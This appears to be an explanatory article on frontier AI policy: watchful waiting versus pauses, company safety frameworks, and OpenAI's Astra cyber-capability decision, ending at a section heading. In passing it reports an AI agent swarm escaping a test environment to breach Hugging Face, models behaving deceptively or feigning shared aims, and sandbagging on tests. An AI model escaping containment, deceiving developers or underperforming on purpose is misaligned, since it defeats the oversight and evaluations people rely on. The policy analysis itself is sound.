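# Waiting to regulate frontier AI: company self-monitoring, later government intervention, and the case against pauses

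## What watchful waiting means in AI policy

In AI policy, watchful waiting means holding off on binding limits for the most capable AI systems while watching them for signs of danger, and intending to step in if those signs appear. The companies that build the systems do most of the watching, largely under voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires them to make or keep. Governments keep the option of mandatory intervention, a legally binding act that restricts, delays or stops the training, internal use or release of a model. People who favour this strategy usually also argue that a pause in AI development would be unworkable or harmful.

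Watchful waiting is a medical term. The US National Cancer Institute's dictionary entry *watchful waiting* defines it as closely watching a patient's condition without treating it unless signs or symptoms appear or change. Doctors may choose it when treatment or repeated testing carries more risk than likely benefit, as with some prostate cancers. The dictionary's entry *active surveillance* describes a stricter variant, in which patients have blood tests, scans and biopsies on a regular schedule and treatment begins when the results show the disease getting worse. AI policy is closer to active surveillance, because companies test their models repeatedly and promise to react to the results before anyone comes to harm. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor who orders tests usually also recommends the treatment, whereas an AI company that tests a model also sells it, and only a government,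 if anyone, has the power to impose a treatment.

"Watchful waiting" is a label used here for a position whose holders seldom use the name. The closest full statement of it comes from Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI. He and Christoph Winter call their version "radical optionality". They argue that governments should avoid over-regulating in the short term and use the time to build the capacity to regulate far more powerful systems, if such systems arrive. In their longer essay, *Radical Optionality*, they assume that this capacity takes a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may run out of time. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sketched the position earlier in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It expected that an international authority would eventually have to inspect the most advanced projects. It suggested that companies could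 begin by voluntarily adopting some of what such an authority might one day require, and that individual countries could then put it into effect.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and "frontier" also describes the companies that build them. In March 2023 the obvious example was OpenAI's GPT-4. By June 2026 it was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the model had upended global cybersecurity. Because the frontier moves, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by what models can do rather than by a fixed amount of computing power.

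Lawmakers have often preferred a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations pose systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher. Officials can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, but compute is only a proxy for the risks they worry about.

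A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a company policy or a law requires further safeguards. One example is the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written such thresholds into a frontier safety framework, the company's own policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. The promises in these frameworks are called if-then commitments because they take the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place".

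Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. For example, engineers might use an unreleased model to write code for the company's next product. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this use, however capable the model is.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors. In its full form, one model plans the experiments, writes the code and runs the training that produces the next, without human involvement. Companies already use AI for parts of this process. Amodei wrote in the same essay that AI models were producing most of the code at major AI companies.

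### The chain of steps

A company may find a danger in its model and remove it, and then no government needs to do anything. Watchful waiting has to prove itself in the other cases, where the company cannot or will not deal with the danger alone. For the strategy to prevent serious harm there, six conditions have to hold:

1. The company detects the danger.
2. It discloses the danger to a government or to the public.
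3. The government decides to act.
4. The government has the power to act.
5. The company complies.
6. All of this happens before the harm does.

Suppose testers find that an unreleased model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. For the government to intervene, their managers have to report the finding rather than dispute the test or keep working on a fix in private. The officials who receive the report have to believe it and judge the danger serious enough to justify an order. They then need a law that covers the model, including its use inside the company, and staff who can tell whether a proposed safeguard works. The company has to obey while its competitors carry on. If its engineers have been using the model for weeks, some of the time available to act has already passed when the report arrives.

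Watchful waiting fails if any one of the six conditions fails. If, for illustration, each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, all six would hold only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Real cases will not follow this arithmetic exactly, because the conditions affect one another. A company that detects a danger late will also disclose it late, while a public scandal can speed up both the government's decision and the company's compliance.

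Detection, disclosure and compliance all depend on the company that an intervention would burden. Some proposals try to reduce that dependence. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees'. They could notice a danger that the company's staff had missed or played down.

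### The range of positions

Watchful waiting sits towards the permissive end of a range that runs from almost no new rules to an open-ended prohibition.

Some people want no special regulation of AI. Bullock describes libertarian-minded writers who argue for "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and help industry write voluntary standards. President Donald Trump has leaned this way. He rejected the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 because he feared losing ground to China, as Homeland Security News Wire reported in *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. But his administration has still intervened to some extent, and Amodei welcomed one of its executive orders as an incremental move towards a greater role for government.

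Transparency laws make developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but don't set a safety standard that models must meet. Amodei classes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, and Anthropic supported all three. OpenAI wants to carry the states' approach into federal law, a plan that its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the federal law would then displace the state laws. The motto "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the idea behind transparency laws well, although the report takes no side on any particular bill. Most supporters of watchful waiting can accept such laws, because disclosure gives a government the information it would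 need to intervene later.

Others want binding safety standards now, and Amodei has joined them. He argues that transparency was the right policy while nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that by June 2026 that time had passed. He proposed rules modelled on aviation safety. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of a model that failed. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that in his November 2026 essay Amodei would also let the government block a training run inside a company. A prominent advocate of waiting has therefore concluded that the signs of danger have appeared, and he worries that the policy response is at least a year behind the technology.

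A conditional pause begins only when a stated danger sign appears and ends when stated safeguards exist. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed something close to this on 30 November 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Parekh observes that they named no government role and no means of enforcement. Amodei, according to Parekh, now favours a similar rule backed by a qualified agency. His binding standards therefore overlap with a conditional pause, even though he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He rejects a general halt but would accept holding back a particular model that lacks matching safeguards.

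The best-known demand for an immediate pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published on 22 March of that year. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the companies did not agree to it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Other AI research could continue.

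The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the open letter in consultation with experts including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The Decoder reported that both men signed it, as did Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's page lists 31,810 signatures, though other counts exceed 33,000. The institute acknowledged that some early names were false. It also acknowledged that the wider reforms it wanted, such as new regulators and a system for tracking large pools of computing power, would take longer than the six-month pause, but it hoped the pause would build political will for them.

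The letter quotes an OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of the computing power they use. The signatories replied: "We agree. That point is now." On paper, both sides accepted outside limits and disagreed about when they should begin. No general pause followed. The World Economic Forum's *How can we best navigate the frontier of AI regulation?* says that nobody had expected one and that the aim was to bring concern about AI into the mainstream. The institute, however, had described a pause by the competing companies as its central hope.

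A ban has no end date, and lifting it takes a new decision. Its supporters want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and would leave most present systems alone. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), with 134,015 signatures, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely and strong public support. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban in the US Congress, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel unveiled a similar bill in Britain, as Common Dreams reported in *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*.

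### From 2023 to 2026

Four months after the open letter, in July 2023, seven companies accepted a set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Company promises remained the main instrument for the next two years. The states were the first to legislate. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, and similar measures followed in New York and Illinois. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found in the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Ramos notes in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that this was not the first such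 escape, and that OpenAI was not the only laboratory to have had one. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models that month, and Anthropic later put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Republic World reported in *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Governments had so far responded "mostly by debating, drafting and waiting", Parekh wrote in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026).

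## The argument for waiting before regulating

Supporters of watchful waiting accept that frontier AI may become dangerous, but they argue that a government should gather evidence and build expertise before writing binding rules, so that it knows what the rules have to prevent. They give four reasons. Rules written before a risk is clear tend to miss it. Regulators know less about the technology than the companies do. A bad rule is hard to remove. Disclosure by the companies places little burden on them and produces evidence for more precise rules later.

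### What early rules get wrong

Amodei defends putting company self-monitoring before government regulation from 2023 to 2025, although he no longer advocates it. Anthropic suspected early on that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might act against human wishes. It did not know what form these risks would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. A law written at that point could have burdened companies with pointless requirements and still missed the main dangers.

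In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock give two examples of rules that became outdated quickly. The US Congress regulated home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and the personal computer made most of the act obsolete almost immediately. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model at the time. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out DeepSeek's other spending, but a cost threshold written in 2024 would still have missed an important model, and changing the threshold would have taken another bill.

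Two selected examples cannot show how often early rules fail, and the problem in the second has an easier solution than waiting. Winter and Bullock themselves recommend that a law let an agency define "frontier model", since an agency can update the definition quickly. A legislature could pass such a law at any time.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a broader review in the UCLA Law Review, found that regulators have often coped well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still emits known pollutants. Regulators have had more trouble with newly discovered mechanisms of harm and with broad, loosely defined capabilities. Frontier AI poses both familiar and unfamiliar risks. A model that finds flaws in software threatens computers in a way security experts understand, but a model that escapes its developers' control would do harm in a way that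 has little precedent. The claim that early rules miss their target is therefore stronger for loss of control than for cyberattacks.

Amodei, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that regulators often lack the knowledge to weigh complicated economic trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, shows how much was unknown about the risk that AI would help people make biological and chemical weapons. An assessor would need to know which steps of production a model makes easier, for whom and by how much, and whether those people could get round the safeguards or steal the model. No existing system clearly posed the risk, so there were no incidents to study. Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, warned that solid answers might come only after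 dangerous systems existed. The lack of evidence is a good reason not to write detailed rules early, but his warning is also a reason to doubt that waiting will produce the evidence in time.

Early rules are also hard to undo. Companies can revise a voluntary policy whenever they like, but Karnofsky points out that each change to a statute means another political fight, and that even handing the job to an agency is difficult to reverse. But the same obstacles make it hard to pass a first law, even an urgent one. Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that made it through Congress and became law in 2023.

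Part of the case for waiting is political. Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety campaigners pushed too hard after ChatGPT appeared. Some officials came away with an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make pathogens, and the campaigners lost credibility when evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. Early safety rules are also easy to oppose because their burdens are immediate and their benefits come years later. In California, the fight over SB 1047 created an organised opposition that will mobilise faster next time. Leicht would have preferred campaigners to focus on government AI safety institutes, which met far less resistance. He concedes that his argument is weaker if the danger jumps suddenly, without smaller incidents as warnings.

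Amodei instead supported transparency, which lets outsiders see a risk forming so that lawmakers can target it precisely. He lists two other measures that kept options open, export controls on chips and the collection of data on AI's effects on jobs. He writes that all of these were "not enough" but felt like all that was possible. His defence therefore rests partly on what was known and partly on what was politically possible. The political constraints explain why Anthropic asked for so little, but they don't show that stronger rules would have been a mistake.

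Amodei's argument for waiting also applied only until the risks became clearer. Claude Mythos Preview made the cybersecurity risks concrete, which removed his reason for holding back, and he believes biological risks may soon become concrete too. Anyone who still supports waiting in 2026 has to say what further evidence would justify regulation.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Amodei also appeals to a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

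The second problem in the dilemma is entrenchment. People build businesses and habits around a technology, and those who profit from it resist change. For example, *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts that countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Regulation did catch up, and the article takes such cases to refute the most pessimistic version of the dilemma. But catching up counts as a success only if the damage does not arrive suddenly or become irreversible first.

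The dilemma alone gives no reason to prefer waiting. A government that regulates early may aim at the wrong thing, and one that waits may act too late. Collingridge's own answer was to make mistakes easy to correct. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, make decisions in small steps, and prefer technologies whose errors people can find and repair quickly. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, because by the time anyone noticed a mistake it would be too expensive to fix. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with his answer to it.

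This advice applies to the technology as well as the law. A government follows only half of it if it keeps its laws flexible while companies build ever larger data centres and the rest of the economy comes to depend on them. Collingridge also thought that competition between firms or countries made it harder to change course, because competitors concentrate on getting further along the same path.

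### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock try to escape both horns by separating the capacity to regulate from the decision to do so. Their argument in *Radical Optionality* has four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, AI may bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to govern them.
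3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Governments will take years to build the institutions for that oversight.

Someone who accepts the first three claims may conclude that governments should avoid committing themselves too soon. Under the fourth claim, this doesn't justify doing nothing, because preparation has to start before the danger is certain.

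Proponents of waiting propose extensive preparation. Companies would report safety test results to a federal agency, and auditors would later check both their safety policies and their compliance. Employees who warned the government of serious dangers would be legally protected even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would test models themselves, set voluntary security standards to prevent the theft of models, and recruit more experts than they currently need. The burden on companies would be small. A federal reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

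Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost without limit on this. They would consider money well spent on a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing and a 5% chance of helping the transition go well. Actual spending is far lower. Bullock notes that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart, although most of the leading companies are American.

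They also accept that preparation might stop being enough, and that substantive regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and grave risks to public safety are appearing. They give no measurable test for that moment, so a government could follow their strategy and never find the evidence clear enough to act. A legislature could reduce that risk by adopting one of their own suggestions and passing a rule now that takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs.

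### A simple decision model

The trade-off becomes easier to see with numbers. The model below is illustrative, and nobody has measured the quantities in it.

- *p* is the chance that the danger is real.
- *H* is the harm if nobody prevents it.
- *C* is the cost of binding rules now, including benefits that the rules delay or prevent.
- *c* is the cost of later and better rules.
- *e* is the chance that early rules prevent the harm.
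- *q* is the chance that a later intervention comes in time to prevent it.

A government that regulates now pays *C* whether or not the danger is real, and it still suffers the harm if the danger is real and the rules fail. Its expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*H*. A government that waits loses nothing if the danger turns out to be imaginary. If the danger is real, it pays *c* when it intervenes in time and suffers *H* when it does not, so its expected loss is *pqc* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H*. Waiting is better when

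*p*(*e* − *q*)*H* + *pqc* < *C*.

Waiting to regulate is worthwhile if the extra harm expected from the delay, plus the expected cost of the later rules, is less than the cost of regulating now.

Suppose that *p* = 0.1, *H* = 1000, *C* = 20, *c* = 10 and *e* = 0.6. Regulating now then has an expected loss of 20 + 40 = 60, and the result depends on *q*:

| Chance that later intervention comes in time (*q*) | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from regulating now | Better choice |
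|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50.5 | 60 | Waiting |
| about 0.40 | 60 | 60 | Equal |
| 0.30 | 70.3 | 60 | Regulating now |

The break-even point is *q* = (*peH* − *C*) / (*p*(*H* − *c*)). It depends little on the cost of the later rules, moving only from 0.40 to 0.42 when *c* rises from 10 to 50. Either doubling the cost of early rules or halving the chance that the danger is real lowers it to 0.20. If early rules have only a 30% chance of working, it falls to 0.10, which is why supporters of waiting emphasize the risk of badly aimed laws.

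The size of the harm, *H*, can decide the comparison either way. At *H* = 300, waiting is better even if later intervention never works, because the early rules cost more than the harm they could be expected to prevent. At *H* = 10,000, waiting is the better choice only if *q*, the chance that later intervention works, is at least 0.58. As *H* grows further, the break-even *q* approaches *e*, the chance that early rules work. The cost of the rules then matters less, and the choice depends increasingly on whether late intervention is about as likely to work as early rules.

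The people in this debate disagree mostly about how bad the worst outcome would be and whether a government could still prevent it later. They differ less on other questions. Amodei wants binding rules now, but he agrees that rules written in 2023 probably would not have worked. Winter and Bullock want to hold off on regulating, but they take the danger seriously enough to spend almost any sum on preparing for it.

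Winter and Bullock answer the claim that *H* is enormous by arguing that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so delaying it could be as harmful as the risks it brings. In the model, *C* would then grow along with *H*. If *C* always equals 2% of *H*, as in the first example, the break-even point stays near 0.40 however large *H* becomes. A critic of waiting therefore has to show that the harm is large compared with the losses the rules would cause, which is much easier to show for light rules than for a long halt.

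The model can also be used to value preparation. Raising *q* from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the expected loss from waiting by about 20, as much as the early rules cost. A government in this example could spend up to 9.5 on the improvement and still do better than by regulating now. This is a simple version of the case for radical optionality. It holds only if the spending raises *q*, and whether intervention can come in time is a separate empirical question.

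### Learning and irreversible harm

The model treats the choice as a single decision with fixed odds, but people learn as they wait. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises two classic economic results on the value of such learning. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, being able to decide differently later has a value of its own, which they called quasi-option value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck generalised the idea in 1994. An irreversible commitment removes the option to wait, so it should have to meet a higher standard than an ordinary investment.

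Both sides can use this result. Supporters of watchful waiting see the irreversible commitment as a law that is hard to repeal, while their critics see it as the release of a technology that nobody can recall. A climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) suggests that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that early action is better when they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. This suggests that the choice for AI should depend on how fast evaluators learn about the dangers compared with how fast the models improve.

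*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about firms adopting AI, names three conditions a delay must meet to have option value: a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss, and a real decision at the end. Governments that wait may meet none of them. They may lack the legal power to stop a model, the harm may have no limit, and they may never set a date or a trigger for deciding.

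*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning directly to AI. In its model, each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows beforehand whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. As long as no disaster happens, people become more confident that none will. If μ is their estimate of the chance that a disaster will ever happen, the odds μ/(1 − μ) fall by a constant percentage each period.

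In this model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. Slower adoption can be better when the technology improves faster, because the potential damage grows with capability and a short delay loses little of the total value of fast-growing future benefits. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too fast. Taxes tailored to each sector would correct this. If a government cannot set them, it can still improve the outcome by prohibiting the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

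This result supports learning before committing, but in Acemoglu and Lensman's model society holds back the technology while it learns, whereas under watchful waiting it holds back the rules. The authors caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, including that people learn about the risk as time passes, however widely they use the technology.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that harms come to light only through real use, so wider use reveals them sooner. If society can reverse adoption, adopting quickly to find out can make sense even when the technology seems slightly more likely to turn out badly than well. To illustrate with numbers that are not Gans's own, suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally weighted periods and, if the technology is harmful, damage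 of 4 in each. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. With learning and easy reversal, it is worthwhile up to 40%. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption in the first period is best only below about 14%.

Gans contrasts learning from public use with "lab learning", which includes testing unreleased models. He is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument has some force for harms like these, because laboratory tests cannot reveal everything that millions of users will do with a model. It has little force for irreversible harms, because people would learn about the danger only as the damage occurred.

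Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. Expanding a technology reveals more about it but risks an irreversible mistake, while letting time pass is safer but delays the benefits. They assume that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and does not bear all the harm it causes. The policy that guarantees the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator raises as reassuring information arrives. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to carry out at every later stage. This matters for watchful waiting, which depends on a promise to act later. Like radical optionality, a speed limit accounts for uncertainty, but it binds companies from the start.

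*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when in the development of AI to insert a fixed period of extra safety research. Delaying that period is worthwhile only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would lose their value before people needed them. Even then, the gain has to exceed the danger that people face in the meantime. If research is equally productive throughout and its findings keep their value, it is best to do the research first.

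### Who has to prove what

Critics object that watchful waiting puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. A company may carry on until someone else shows that its model is dangerous, even though the company has the best information and earns the profits. Under the strictest form of the precautionary principle, the company would have to prove its model safe before going ahead.

Winter and Bullock reply that this would forbid every important new technology, because none comes without risk, and that it does not account for the harm regulation itself can do. They believe that excessive regulation kept nuclear power from replacing dirtier fuels, and that the resulting air pollution probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010. But the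 same article attributes the good safety record of nuclear power and civil aviation to precautions built into their design, operating procedures and training, so these industries became safe partly because people demanded caution before accidents happened.

When neither risks nor benefits can be measured, Winter and Bullock rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. They acknowledge that this has sometimes required government action, such as the international agreement that protected the ozone layer. The rule is reasonable for an average technology, but it is weak evidence about one whose worst outcome might be far outside past experience. Under their own first assumption, governments should take that possibility seriously.

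The burden of proof can also be divided between developers and critics. Amodei's proposal to test models as regulators test aircraft would require developers to meet a safety standard, but not to prove that nothing could go wrong. A government can often leave the burden with the critics of an ordinary product because it can withdraw the product if it turns out badly. The case for shifting at least part of the burden to the developer gets stronger as the harm becomes harder to reverse.

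### Whether governments will be ready

The second common objection is that waiting uses up the time a government needs to prepare. A regulator can't hire experts, secure its computers and learn to test frontier models in the week after a warning. Winter and Bullock agree, and reply that governments should begin preparing at once. This answers the objection to their own proposal, but not to waiting as governments have practised it. They report that the United States and the European Union both struggle to hire AI specialists, that private salaries can be many times higher than public ones, and that nobody gives a Senate bill for federal evaluations a serious chance of passing. A government that postpones both the rules and the preparation has a low *q* and can't claim the benefits of optionality.

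Karnofsky adds that the science of managing AI risks could take decades to mature, and that holding off on all safety practices until it does could keep it immature. He recommends trying imperfect measures early and revising them often. For example, a law could require outside audits but leave the details to companies, or a government could set up an institute that publishes findings but has no power to enforce them. These measures would produce information without locking today's ideas into law.

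People suspicious of government have the opposite worry, that officials who acquire new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock admits that he cannot rule this out, but he expects companies to benefit from a competent regulator too. If the public suddenly demanded action, a government that understood the technology could respond more precisely than one that did not. He and Winter rely on oversight by elected politicians to prevent abuse. They also deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their proposals, because writing on the concentration of power had convinced them that governments might abuse such powers. They cite a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which officials appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for a lawful position in a contract negotiation. Their concern is reasonable,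 but without emergency powers a government could follow all their advice on information, testing and staff, recognise a dangerous model in good time, and still have no clear legal power to stop it.

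## How companies monitor their own models

Companies that follow a frontier safety framework name a dangerous ability and set the level at which it would require new safeguards. They then test their models for the ability, judge whether a model has reached that level, and apply the safeguards if it has. Outsiders sometimes help with the testing, but the company makes the decisions.

### If-then commitments

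In September 2023 METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests frontier models, proposed that companies adopt "responsible scaling policies". A company would state in advance which model abilities it could handle safely with its existing protections. If a model exceeded those abilities, the company would stop deploying it, or stop building stronger ones, until the protections improved. Anthropic published a policy of this kind the same month, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework.

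Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), explains the general idea. He expected models' abilities to change quickly and unpredictably. An if-then commitment lets a company prepare for that without slowing work on models that are not yet dangerous. It also suits people who disagree about the danger, because a sceptic who thinks the dangerous ability will never appear expects that the company will never have to act on the promise.

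In a later essay, Karnofsky (2024) included a delay clause in the formula, under which a company holds a model back if the safeguards aren't ready when the ability appears. Without that clause, the company could release the model anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, Semafor reported.

The companies also choose the triggers. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as a model behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims. The essay argues that models have now done, or nearly done, everything on the list, and that companies should pause because nobody knows which safeguards would be enough. The list was drawn up with hindsight, so it can't show what anyone would have signed in 2020. But a company that writes its triggers while already testing its next model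 can easily leave out warning signs that people have got used to.

### What the frameworks contain

Twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The companies borrow from one another. OpenAI credits Meta's framework for part of how it chooses which dangers to track, and its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

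OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a detailed example. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability if it could plausibly lead to such harm, if testers can measure it, and if the harm would be either immediate or impossible to repair. The harm must also be new, in the sense that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. OpenAI tracks three areas and sets two thresholds in each:

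| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | The model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known or new biological one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
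| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model does AI research without people, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI requires a model at the High level to have adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level it requires them during development too, because a model that can break into well-protected systems could do harm from inside the laboratory. OpenAI also studies several abilities for which it has set no thresholds, including sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. It no longer tracks persuasion as a danger, a change it explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

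Companies have acted on such frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

### The Astra decision

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. The company took four weeks to go from suspicion to release.

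On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber abilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

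On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models practise tasks and earn rewards for success. The pause applied to the latest models intended for release and was partly a response to the breach of Hugging Face. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it began releasing the model two days later.

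OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, reports that testers began with a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra got a perfect score, but OpenAI suspected that it had learned about some of the flaws in training, so staff built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

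OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra a well-protected browser and operating system to attack in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to try the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Breaking into the operating system also took 12 hours.

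Irregular, an outside security firm, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's decision therefore relied heavily on what its own experts had seen.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews such evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision, but no outsider has a vote. The Financial Times, as cited in Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, reported that OpenAI had also just dissolved the preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed severe risks, and moved its work to other teams at the end of July.

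The safeguards made Astra harder to trick. In one set of tests, it refused 91.5% of prompts designed to elicit forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. It also added a monitor that could stop Astra in the middle of a task, and warned customers that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI found a dangerous ability, disclosed it and responded before release, which is roughly how the if-then model is supposed to work. It also wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards sufficient.

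### Tests that models outgrow

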